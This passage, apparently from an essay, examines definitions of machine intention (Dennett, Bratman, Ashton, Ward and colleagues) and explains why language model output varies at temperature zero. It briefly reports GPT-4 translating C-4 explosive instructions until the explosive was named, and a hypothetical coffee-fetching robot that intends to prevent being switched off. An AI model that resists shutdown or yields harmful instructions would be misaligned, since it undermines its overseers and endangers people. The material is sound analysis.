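| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The AI would give the new patients treatment B with the first world model and treatment A with the second, even though its aim and past behaviour are the same in both cases. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes lets us rule out some choices in a new setting.

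The same is true of people. We may know that a doctor wants her patients to recover and still be unable to predict what she will prescribe in an unfamiliar case, because we don't know what she believes about it. She still has that aim, but a good summary of her past behaviour can leave out part of what guides her. With a machine, we can also change what its actions bring about and see whether it adapts, as *Discovering Agents* proposes.

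### What people attribute to machines

If intentions are patterns that we detect by taking a stance, when do people take it? In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States short descriptions of events, such as a road accident, a biased hiring decision or the misuse of a national flag. They randomly assigned each participant to read that either a human or a machine had done it, and 150 to 200 people read each version. Participants judged machines mainly by how much harm they had done, but judged humans by harm and intention together.

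The participants attributed some intention to machines. They tended to rate humans as acting with either a lot of intention or very little, while their ratings for machines fell around a single level. This helps explain why they excused a human driver more readily than a self-driving car in a clear accident, but judged a human more harshly than a machine for a biased hiring decision. A customer who suspects a bank of discrimination might be angrier with a clerk than with the loan program, even if both had turned him down for the same reason.

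These participants were reacting to written stories, not to machines they had used, and the book came out before chatbots like ChatGPT were in everyday use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasons to expect that people will very readily credit current chatbots with intentions. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described chases, fights and escapes. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, felt it understood them. Some researchers explain this tendency by evolution, since mistaking a bush for a predator is safer than failing to notice a real predator. Language strengthens the impression, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Even users who know they are talking to a program may respond as if it had a mind.

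The impression that something has intentions is therefore weak evidence that it does. People who watched Heider and Simmel's film saw fear and pursuit in shapes that had neither. Dennett's test is stricter because it requires predictions that come true. But successful predictions may also lead us to attribute an intention to the wrong thing. In another comment on jbkjr's post, Chris_Leong imagines a metal ball that seems to act with a purpose because a magnet controls it. If someone moves the magnet so that the ball always gets around obstacles, we may predict the ball's movements very well by assuming that it wants to get to the other side, but the aim is that of the person moving the magnet.

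A defender of the pattern view can reply that we chose the wrong system, and that the pattern belongs to the ball, the magnet and the person together. If the person walks away, the ball stops and our predictions fail. The loan program is similar. Someone who knows the bank's aims can often guess the program's answers, as long as the bank keeps its limits up to date. But if the bank decides it can afford to lend 8 thousand and nobody changes the code, the program will keep refusing loans of that size.

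## The view that intention is acting for the sake of an outcome

On the last of the five views, to intend an outcome is to act in order to bring it about. A clerk who refused loans of 8 thousand to protect the bank would have a reason to stop once the bank could afford them. The loan program has no such reason, because the bank's safety plays no part in how it reaches its answer. This is why, on this view, the clerk intends something by refusing and the program doesn't. The view therefore requires us to ask why a system produces its output, and several researchers have tried to make that question precise enough to apply to software.

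### Intention as a commitment

The philosopher Bratman (1987) started from plans for the future. Someone may want to go to the bakery and also want to stay in bed, and those desires can compete all morning. Intending to go settles the question. Bridewell writes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* that she then doesn't have to deliberate again when it is time to leave, and other people can rely on her going. It also lets her make further plans based on the decision, such as having a sandwich tomorrow, and rule out buying more than she can carry home.

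Cohen and Levesque summed this up in 1990 as "choice with commitment". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that, on this account, an agent has to work out how to carry out its intentions and keeps track of whether its attempts are working. But an agent need not intend every side effect it expects. The woman knows that walking to the bakery will wear down her shoes, but she makes no plans to wear them down and won't try again if the walk doesn't do so.

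The bank set the loan program's upper limit, and the limit doesn't constrain the program's later plans, because the program makes none. The limit therefore looks only a little like a settled question.

Some programs store commitments explicitly. Belief-desire-intention software, which grew out of Bratman's work, keeps separate records of the information it treats as true, the goals it could pursue and the courses of action it has selected. In each cycle, the program takes in new events, generates options, selects one, adds a plan for it to its list of intentions and carries out the next step. It then drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that has become impossible. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) remark in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that such a program's intentions are easy to find because one can read them in the code.

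Labelling a stored item "intention" does not prove that it is one. A programmer could rename the loan program's upper limit "intention" without changing a single answer. Whether the item is an intention depends on how it functions, and in this software it partly functions as one, since it persists, guides later steps and goes away when it no longer has a purpose. Bridewell thinks that a lot is still missing. If we know what a person is planning, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her, but a program of this type may show no such connection.

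Language models have no list of intentions to inspect, so researchers have to look for commitment in other ways. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test on a model choosing moves on a grid. The researchers interrupted its written reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence saying that a second look at the grid showed the model's second choice to be the correct move, and then made it choose immediately. Their main analysis covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made in the original run. When the model had given that eventual move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. When the probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5 percent of cases.

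Bratman didn't think that people should stick to their plans whatever happens, so what looks like very weak commitment here may be a reasonable response to new information. The added sentence seemed to report a fresh look at the grid, and a walker who notices that she has been holding her map upside down will also change direction. The result may be better evidence of how much the model relies on its own notes than of whether it can commit to anything.

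### Ashton's conditions for intent in algorithms

The law has a practical interest in these questions, because whether a killing is murder can depend on what the killer intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law to say when an algorithm intends a result. The algorithm needs certain capacities before the question even arises. It must be able to choose actions that change the world, predict their results using its own model of what causes what, make plans that depend on circumstances, and prefer some states of the world to others. An agent of this sort directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

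- **Free choice:** it could have chosen a different action.
- **Knowledge:** it is able to observe or infer the result.
- **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- **Aim:** it aims at the result or desires it, or else some other action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

An intended outcome needn't be likely, and the attempt needn't succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and Ashton points out that otherwise people could attempt long shots without being punished. Ordinary judgments about doing something *intentionally* are a little stricter. Bridewell cites experiments by Malle and Knobe in which people treated skill as part of intentional action, so a beginner who hits the bullseye with her first dart meant to hit it but perhaps didn't do so intentionally.

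Ashton also counts the necessary means to an intended end as intended. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his long-term aim was the opposite.

The second half of the aim condition can erase the distinction between direct and oblique intent. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. Ashton says that he obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they are a practically certain side effect of what he is aiming at. But he could have left the bomb at home, which was less likely to kill them, so their deaths also meet the definition of direct intent. Ashton defends this part of the condition as a description of what courts do when they can't observe what someone was thinking. If a man points a loaded gun at somebody and fires, courts infer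 that he meant to do harm. That is a reasonable way to treat evidence, but as a definition it makes almost every avoidable and foreseen effect an aim.

The loan program fails whichever half we use. Even if it could have approved 8 thousand, it doesn't estimate how a refusal will affect the bank or the customer.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) replaces the aim condition with a question about what the agent would have done otherwise. It builds up its definition in three steps, the first of which is the most important. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if, were another action also guaranteed to cause that outcome, the other action would be just as good for the agent.

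In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The same test works with numbers. Suppose the bank replaces its loan program with an agent that earns a fee of 100 for approving a certain loan and pays 20 in costs. Approving is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent approves. If the fee would arrive even after a refusal, refusing would be worth 100 and the agent would refuse. It therefore approved the loan in order to get the fee. Approving also sends the applicant a letter, which is worth nothing to the agent. If the letter went out either way, refusing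 would still be worth 0 and the agent would still approve, so it didn't intend to send the letter.

Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Ward and colleagues use a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Like the climber in Davidson's example, whose nerves loosen his grip on the rope, Louis gets what he wanted by accident. He didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Ward and colleagues therefore apply their test to the world as the agent represents it.

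The second step deals with agents who have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help, to make her friends think well of her and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 40 to her and the donation costs 50, so giving is worth 120 − 50 = 70. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth 40, and she would still give. By the first test, then, she intended none of them. If two were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 80, and she would stop giving. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a *set* of outcomes to pass the test, as long as no smaller part of the set would pass by itself. Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intended all three. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, doesn't belong to any such set, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

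The third step deals with chance. A spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the minefield by itself. The spy wanted this, but she didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever she did. So the definition has to specify the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome, and again it includes only as many as the test requires.

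Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative policy and *U* the total value to the agent of what happens. The agent intends the outcomes *Y* in circumstances *W* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as π would have made it],

where E stands for the expected value, and if the inequality fails for every smaller choice of *Y* or *W*. For the agent that earns the fee, this is 80 ≤ 100.

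Ward and colleagues show that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it can't affect. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allows such intentions. Suppose a program recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. It would get the most reward if a user fell asleep with the app running, and under the earlier definition it intends this even though it has no way of sending anyone to sleep. Ward and colleagues' definition also counts the means to an outcome as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to obtain the beans, and if somebody tries to switch it off before it has finished, it intends to prevent that.

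The restriction to the smallest sets has the less welcome result that a change in costs can change whether the agent intends an outcome, even if its attitude to that outcome stays the same. Suppose our agent also receives a bonus of 5 for each approval. With costs of 20, approving is worth 85. Guaranteeing the fee is enough to make refusing better, so the bonus doesn't count as intended. But if the costs fall to 3, approving is worth 102. Guaranteeing the fee makes refusing worth only 100, while guaranteeing both makes it worth 105, so now the agent intends the bonus as well. A defender could reply that the bonus becomes part of the reason for approving only when it is needed to change which option is better. That fits the idea of a reason that makes a difference, but people also speak of intending to get things they would have been willing to do without.

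Another worry is that people do some things for no particular reason. Anscombe accepted that such idle actions can be intentional, and a clerk who doodles on an application form surely does so on purpose. We could treat the doodling itself as the outcome he values, but then it is hard to imagine guaranteeing him that outcome while he does something else.

Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects, while Ashton follows the law in counting practically certain ones as obliquely intended. Some courts could therefore find Bob guilty of intentionally destroying Alice's car, even though he did not intend to under Ward and colleagues' definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts that definition but applies it to design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason an algorithm has its structure. By that standard the refusal of 8 thousand is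 intentional, since the bank's programmer wrote the second question to produce it. But the reason was the programmer's, so this is again derived intention.

### Tests on learning agents and language models

We usually can't inspect what an AI system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. The test is to fix an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does the best it can, however its environment changes, and departs from its usual policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

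They first applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as before. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for running right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

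They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, the model told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model gave its first answer to get him to seek help. In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped if the user mentioned bananas, but kept going if the user mentioned apples.

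GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and it is hard to write a sentence that does only that.

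All of these were single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues report no success rates for GPT-4. They also had to judge when two replies differed enough to count as different actions. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) address the second problem in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. A language model's actions are implicit in strings of text, and two quite different strings can amount to the same action. They therefore compare broader features of what a model did and what it would have done, and try the method on text-based games. Others have started to look inside the models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to read out a model's current sub-goal and to change it.

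The tests also differ from the definition. Strictly speaking, the behavioural version requires the system's *policy* to change when the outcome is guaranteed, but GPT-4 had the same weights in both conversations about aspirin. Its reply changed only because the input did. If a change in output is enough, then a thermostat intends to keep the room warm, because it stops heating when somebody lights a fire. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and recommend it mainly for those that behave like rational agents.

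The looser reading of the test matters for the determinism definition because a program with one fixed mapping from input to output can pass it, as long as its input shows when the outcome is already secure and its output changes in response. The loan program can't pass because its only input is the sum.

### Intention by degrees

A system may also pursue an outcome imperfectly, especially if it can't see everything or its actions don't always work. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose an "intention quotient" for such cases. Let *P* be the probability that an event happens if the agent follows its actual policy, *P*max the probability under the policy most likely to bring the event about, and *P*min the probability under the policy least likely to. Then

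intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian. The most careful driver would hit him with probability 0.1, the most murderous with probability 0.9, and this car with probability 0.7. The car's quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The denominator is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the car's choices could change the probability of hitting him. If even the most careful driver could hardly have avoided the pedestrian, a high quotient is very weak evidence of intention.

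They simulated a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low for a verdict. So they varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility until the average scope of agency reached 0.5 and the quotient was above 0.75 or below 0.25, or until they had tried 100 scenarios. They did this for three driving programs:

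| Driving program | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

All three programs were deterministic, so a fixed response to each situation was compatible with all three results.

A high quotient shows that the car drove much as it would have if it had been trying to hit someone. But a car trying only to arrive early, with no regard for pedestrians, might drive the same way. Ward and colleagues' test would, in principle, distinguish the two. If the pedestrian were certain to be hit however the car drove, a car trying to hit them would have no further reason to speed, but a car trying to arrive early still would. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that they can offer only incomplete evidence, partly because they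 don't know what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the two measures as tools for working out responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

In June 2026, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, proposed a definition that also comes in degrees but doesn't mention any particular goal. Two of them work at Utrecht University. They took five features of intentional action from neuroscience and found a measure for each in information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing tells us about another:

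- **Conflict:** the current situation leaves it uncertain what the agent will do.
- **Control:** the agent does something even though cues around it made that less likely.
- **Memory:** its past actions tell us something about its next one.
- **Endogeny:** no single event in its surroundings predicts what it will do.
- **Complexity:** several events taken together do help to predict it.

They measure control by how far a cue *e* lowers the probability of the action *a* that the agent takes, using log₂(*p*(*a* given *e*) / *p*(*a*)). For example, a man might walk straight to work on 90 percent of all mornings, but on only 45 percent of mornings when there is a banknote on the pavement. If he sees a banknote and walks on, the result is log₂(0.45 / 0.9) = −1, so he has resisted one bit of distraction.

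No feature is enough by itself. Someone who picks each action by rolling a die has a lot of conflict (log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits), but we wouldn't normally say that he meant to do whatever came up. Pandžić and colleagues have not yet tested the definition on real systems, but they have published what they expect to find:

| Feature | Random agent | Reflex agent | Agent that learns without a model of the world | Agent that learns with one |
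|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | high | low | medium | medium |
| Control | none | none | some | strong |
| Memory, endogeny and complexity (each) | low | low | medium | high |

The loan program belongs with the reflex agents. Its conflict is zero because the sum leaves no doubt about the answer, and the customer's request alone predicts everything it does. Under this definition, giving the same output for the same input counts against intention, although the determinism definition treats it as intention.

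But the definition doesn't exclude all deterministic systems, because it measures conflict using only the current situation. Suppose a lamp switches itself on and off in turn, whatever is going on around it. Someone who sees only its surroundings can't tell whether it will be on next, so it has one bit of conflict. It also has memory, because its last action determines its next one, and no outside event predicts what it does. The lamp therefore has three of the five features, though it isn't trying to do anything. Pandžić and colleagues can answer that it lacks the other two. But they use memory as a stand-in for having a goal, and the lamp shows that memory can be high without one.

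### Agents with no model of the world

Some agents trained by reinforcement learning use a model of the world to predict what their actions will lead to. Others, called "model-free", learn by trial and error which action tends to earn reward in which situation, and afterwards look up the action. A model-free loan agent would approve a request for 5 thousand without predicting that a fee will follow, because approving such requests had earned high rewards in training.

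Ashton's conditions for intention require an agent to foresee, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result. Model-free agents are a difficulty for these conditions because, as Ashton noted in 2021, they might not explicitly predict any results. But Ashton also suggested that they plan implicitly, since later rewards affect how they value earlier situations.

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), Ashton and Franklin argue that model-free reinforcement learning agents can have intentions. They compare these agents to people acting quickly and from habit, which psychologists call System 1 thinking. A driver who changes gear without thinking still does it intentionally, and Davidson agreed that people don't deliberate before every intentional act. Ashton and Franklin then apply the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's account, in which someone acts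 intending to bring about a result if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The agent's reward takes the place of wanting. Its training takes the place of the belief and its influence, since training made the action more likely because the action led to the result.

They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, so they also use another of Duff's tests, which says that an agent intends an effect if she would consider the action a failure without it. Many model-free agents estimate how much reward to expect, which makes something like disappointment possible. Suppose our loan agent expects 80 from approving. It gets −20 if the fee doesn't arrive, but still gets 80 if the letter doesn't. By this test, the agent intends the fee and not the letter, which is also the result of Ward and colleagues' test.

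The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whose work Ashton and Franklin rely, thinks that a habitual action can be intentional without a conscious intention at the time, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention earlier. This weakens the comparison with habits, because a model-free agent never made a conscious decision like the driver's decision to learn to drive.

Suppose the bank abolishes the fee after training. An agent that predicts the results of its actions, and learns of the change, will stop approving loans that lose 20 each. A model-free agent will keep approving them, because nothing in its lookup refers to the fee. The model-free agent would also keep approving them if somebody guaranteed it the fee in advance, unless similar cases had come up in training. It seems odd to say that this agent approves loans for the sake of the fee when neither removing the fee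 nor guaranteeing it changes what the agent does.

Ashton and Franklin partly accept this. They conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only together with the environment that trained it. This places the sensitivity to outcomes in the agent's history instead of in the finished agent, much as some researchers define agents by how training would have adapted them. The position is coherent, but the intention it describes is strange, since the agent that now acts can't use it to adjust to anything new. Ashton's original requirement of foresight fits better with the idea that an intention guides what the agent does.

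### Fixed programs that fail and random ones that pass

Suppose the agent that calculates its fee earns 100 only for loans above 3 thousand and below 7 thousand, and pays 20 for every approval. It will then approve exactly the requests that the handwritten loan program approves, and both are deterministic. But the agent approves for the sake of the fee, and the loan program doesn't approve for the sake of anything. A list of sums and answers can't show this difference, but guaranteeing the fee whatever the agent answers would. The agent would stop approving loans, since each approval would only lose it 20, while the loan program would approve the same requests as before.

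Suppose the agent can earn the fee through either of two partner banks, on identical terms, and uses a random number to choose between them. The same request goes to one bank today and to the other tomorrow. On the strong form of the determinism definition, the agent intends neither output. By Ward and colleagues' test, it still intends to get the fee, since it would refuse the loan if the fee were coming anyway. We judge people the same way when we say that a woman who tosses a coin to choose between two cafés intends to have coffee.

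Acting at random doesn't make software intentional either. A learning agent often begins by trying actions at random, and Ashton doubts that it can intend their results, since it is acting to discover them.

Ward and colleagues include random agents by treating every policy as a deterministic function of its inputs, one of which can be a private random seed. A defender of the determinism definition might do the same and say that the agent with two partner banks is deterministic once we count the seed as part of its input. Under the definition, the agent would then have a long list of intentions, such as sending a request for 5 thousand to the first bank when the seed is 17 and to the second when it is 18. But the agent has no preference between the banks, and the list leaves out the fee, which is the only thing it is after.

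## Whether machine learning systems give the same output for the same input

The bank's trained network always outputs a refusal for an input of 8 thousand, but a customer who asks a language model the same question twice will often get two different replies. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the program usually picks its words by random sampling. The rest comes from how companies run the models, and it remains when they turn sampling off.

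### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Suppose the bank uses a language model to answer a request for 8 thousand, and only three tokens are in the running: "refuse" with a score of 2, "approve" with 1 and "defer" with 0. The program turns each score *z* into a probability:

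*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, a number that the operator chooses. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "refuse" gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.665. Other temperatures give other probabilities from the same scores:

| Temperature | "refuse" | "approve" | "defer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
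| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A low temperature makes the leading token even more likely, and a high one evens out the chances.

To sample, the program divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, "refuse" gets the segment from 0 to 0.665, "approve" the segment from 0.665 to 0.910, and "defer" the rest. The program then generates a number between 0 and 1, and if the number is 0.7, it writes "approve". As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), these numbers only look random, because they come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and seed, and compute exactly the same scores, they will pick the same first token, add it to the text, pick the same second token, and so on to the end.

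When a program acts on the text, a difference of one token can change what the program does. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer service agent handles the same refund dispute twice. The two runs start identically, then differ in one token, so one looks up the order and the other passes the case to a human.

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the token with the highest score instead. This requires no random number, and the software breaks exact ties in a fixed way, typically by taking the one that comes first in the vocabulary. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same text.

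### Why the text still varies at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives both sums. It also describes adding eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

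A model computes its scores through a vast number of such additions. A change in the last digit hardly ever matters, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one scores higher. The rest of the text may then differ, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs is that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three causes of indeterminism, along with rounding and the tendency of deep networks to amplify small differences. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some calculations on these chips work this way, but says the ones a language model normally uses to generate text do not. When a chip multiplied the same two large tables of numbers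 a thousand times, the results were identical.

On this account, the order of addition changes because a server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The server's software divides up the arithmetic in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size, and dividing it differently changes the order. The same question may therefore get a different answer at a busy time of day than at a quiet one.

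Thinking Machines Lab tested how much difference this makes by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

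The test used one prompt and one model, so the number 80 has no general significance. But the fix removed all the variation without controlling the order in which parallel calculations finished, which is good evidence that batches were the cause here.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. They pass each token through only a few of the network's many parts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that these parts have limited capacity, so other customers' requests can affect which parts process a given customer's token.

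The bank's loan network also adds up rounded numbers, and if the bank ran it on large batches, its scores might vary in the last few digits. But the network has only two possible answers, and that variation could change the result only if their scores were almost equal, which they are not for a request of 8 thousand.

### Unrepeatable runs as a basis for agency

Karelin and colleagues suggest that unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for agency in AI, which is almost the opposite of the determinism definition. Several of them study artificial life, and they argue that a program that anyone can rerun with the same result has nothing at stake, because nothing that happens to it is final. They consider a run that nobody can repeat "mortal" by comparison. They also think that if everything a system does is fixed in advance, meaning can't affect what it does.

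They don't think randomness is enough. To pass the test they propose, a system must be unpredictable and still keep producing meaningful output that suits its circumstances. A system also fails if its randomness could be removed without affecting its behaviour.

The Feynman experiment suggests that the Qwen model would fail. Removing the variation produced one biography instead of 80 different ones, and where the texts first differed, both versions were true, since Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines Lab didn't compare the quality of the texts, so it could have missed some benefit, but it is hard to imagine how a model would benefit from rounding errors that depend on how busy its server is. Deliberate sampling is a better candidate, since it can prevent repetitive text. But an operator can make sampled text repeatable by fixing the seed, without making any particular text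 worse. The variety seems to be the useful part, and it doesn't require unrepeatable runs.

### How common reproducible output is

Engineers now have several ways to make a language model give exactly the same output for the same input, although most have drawbacks. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, each have a mode for this. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists supported models from more than a dozen families, but the feature is in beta, operators have to switch it on, and the documentation calls the default mode "non-deterministic". In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers reported that their deterministic mode was about 34 percent slower on average. SGLang's mode also lets users set a seed for each request, so that they can reproduce even sampled text.

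Making output reproducible for one customer can also slow the service for others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed reproducible output. All eleven had to go through the slower routines, so total output fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why reproducible output was then largely confined to debugging and verification. It is also used in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built routines that don't depend on the batch into the software it uses to train its V4 model.

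Even the special modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran the same prompts through vLLM and SGLang while varying conditions such as the other requests in the batch and whether the program reused stored results from an earlier request. They checked whether the scores were identical down to the last bit. Three of the four reproducible set-ups they tried passed every comparison with a small Llama model, but all four showed mismatches under every kind of variation with a small Gemma model. A mismatch in the scores may not change any words in the output, so these results don't show how often a customer would notice. Qin and colleagues also built their own program, which passed all 5,488 comparisons, and used proof-checking software to verify that its results don't depend on such conditions.

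Customers of the strongest commercial models often can't set the temperature to zero. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests in which the model reasons before answering, as GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to leave it out. For models that accept the setting, Anthropic's documentation page *Method* warns that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at zero. The AI company Cohere lets customers send a seed to get the same text again, but warns that an update to the model may invalidate the seed.

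The loan network gives the same output for the same input, as the determinism definition requires, but most language models do not as their customers encounter them. Engineers can make many models do so if they accept slower service. The strong form of the definition makes intention depend on something strange, because it implies that the Qwen model came to intend its biography of Feynman when researchers changed the order of some additions.

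### What counts as the input

A better reply is that the customer never gave the model the same input twice. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the server is deterministic as a whole, since the same set of requests from all users always produces the same set of outputs. But a single customer doesn't know or control what others are asking, so their requests are effectively random to her.

Hydari and Iqbal express a similar contrast in two formulas. Let *S* be the agent's current state, including its instructions, its stored memory and what it has found out from its surroundings. *P* is the set of probabilities the model computes from *S*, *D* is the procedure that picks tokens, and *R* is the state of the random number generator. If we leave *R* out, the output *Y* is a draw from a distribution:

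*Y* ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*)).

If we include *R* and keep the weights, software and hardware fixed, the output is a function of its inputs:

*Y* = *D*(*P*(· | *S*), *R*).

Both formulas describe the same machine doing the same thing.

Suppose the bank's language model refuses a request for 8 thousand on Monday and approves another for the same amount on Tuesday. If the amount is the whole input, the strong form implies that the model intended neither answer. If the input also includes the seed, the stored memory and the rest of the batch, the strong form implies that it intended both. The verdict therefore depends on what we count as input, even when nothing about the machine changes.

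The handwritten loan program doesn't have this problem. Its answer depends only on the sum, so it remains deterministic whatever else we add to its input. The problem arises for programs whose output depends on several things, and these include nearly all the systems whose intentions people argue about.

The strong form denies intentions to models that sample. A defender could avoid this by counting everything that affects the output as input, which makes almost any program deterministic. But a power surge affects the output too. If the surge is part of the input, the program always approves 8 thousand when it receives that sum together with exactly that surge. Under the definition, the program then intends to approve 8 thousand, and the wrong answer no longer counts as an accident.

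Defining input as only what arrives through the computer's network connection would exclude the surge but include the other customers' requests. It would also make intention depend on where the seed comes from. Two companies might run the same model with the same seeds and send out the same replies, but one lets customers supply the seed while the other generates it on the server. Under this rule, only the first company's model would intend its replies.

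The code lists each function's inputs, but this doesn't settle which inputs are the machine's, because functions call other functions. The bank's software could have one function that takes the sum, generates a seed and passes both to a second function, which produces the answer. The first function can give different answers for the same sum, while the second always gives the same answer for the same sum and seed. The definition doesn't specify which function is the machine.

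The input could also be defined as whatever the person asking knows or controls. This definition is clear enough and doesn't mention the machine's purpose. But it implies that the model intended Monday's refusal if an engineer who can see the seed and the whole batch is asking, and didn't if the customer is. If an intention is a state of the machine that guides what it does, it can't depend on who is asking.

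Qin and colleagues had to decide what counts as the same input before they could prove anything about their program. They hold the weights, hardware and software fixed, and count two requests as the same if they have the same prompt and the same starting state for sampling. They leave out the batch, the stored results and the order in which the server handles requests, because these are supposed to affect the server's speed but not its answers. This choice is sensible, but it depends on what the server is for. A bank that wanted to lend less at busy times would count the number of requests as part of the input.

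A defender of the definition can always stipulate what counts as the input, but the stipulations that give believable verdicts seem to depend on the machine's purpose. The definition was meant to let us determine what a machine intends without first knowing its purpose.

### A poker program that bluffs at random

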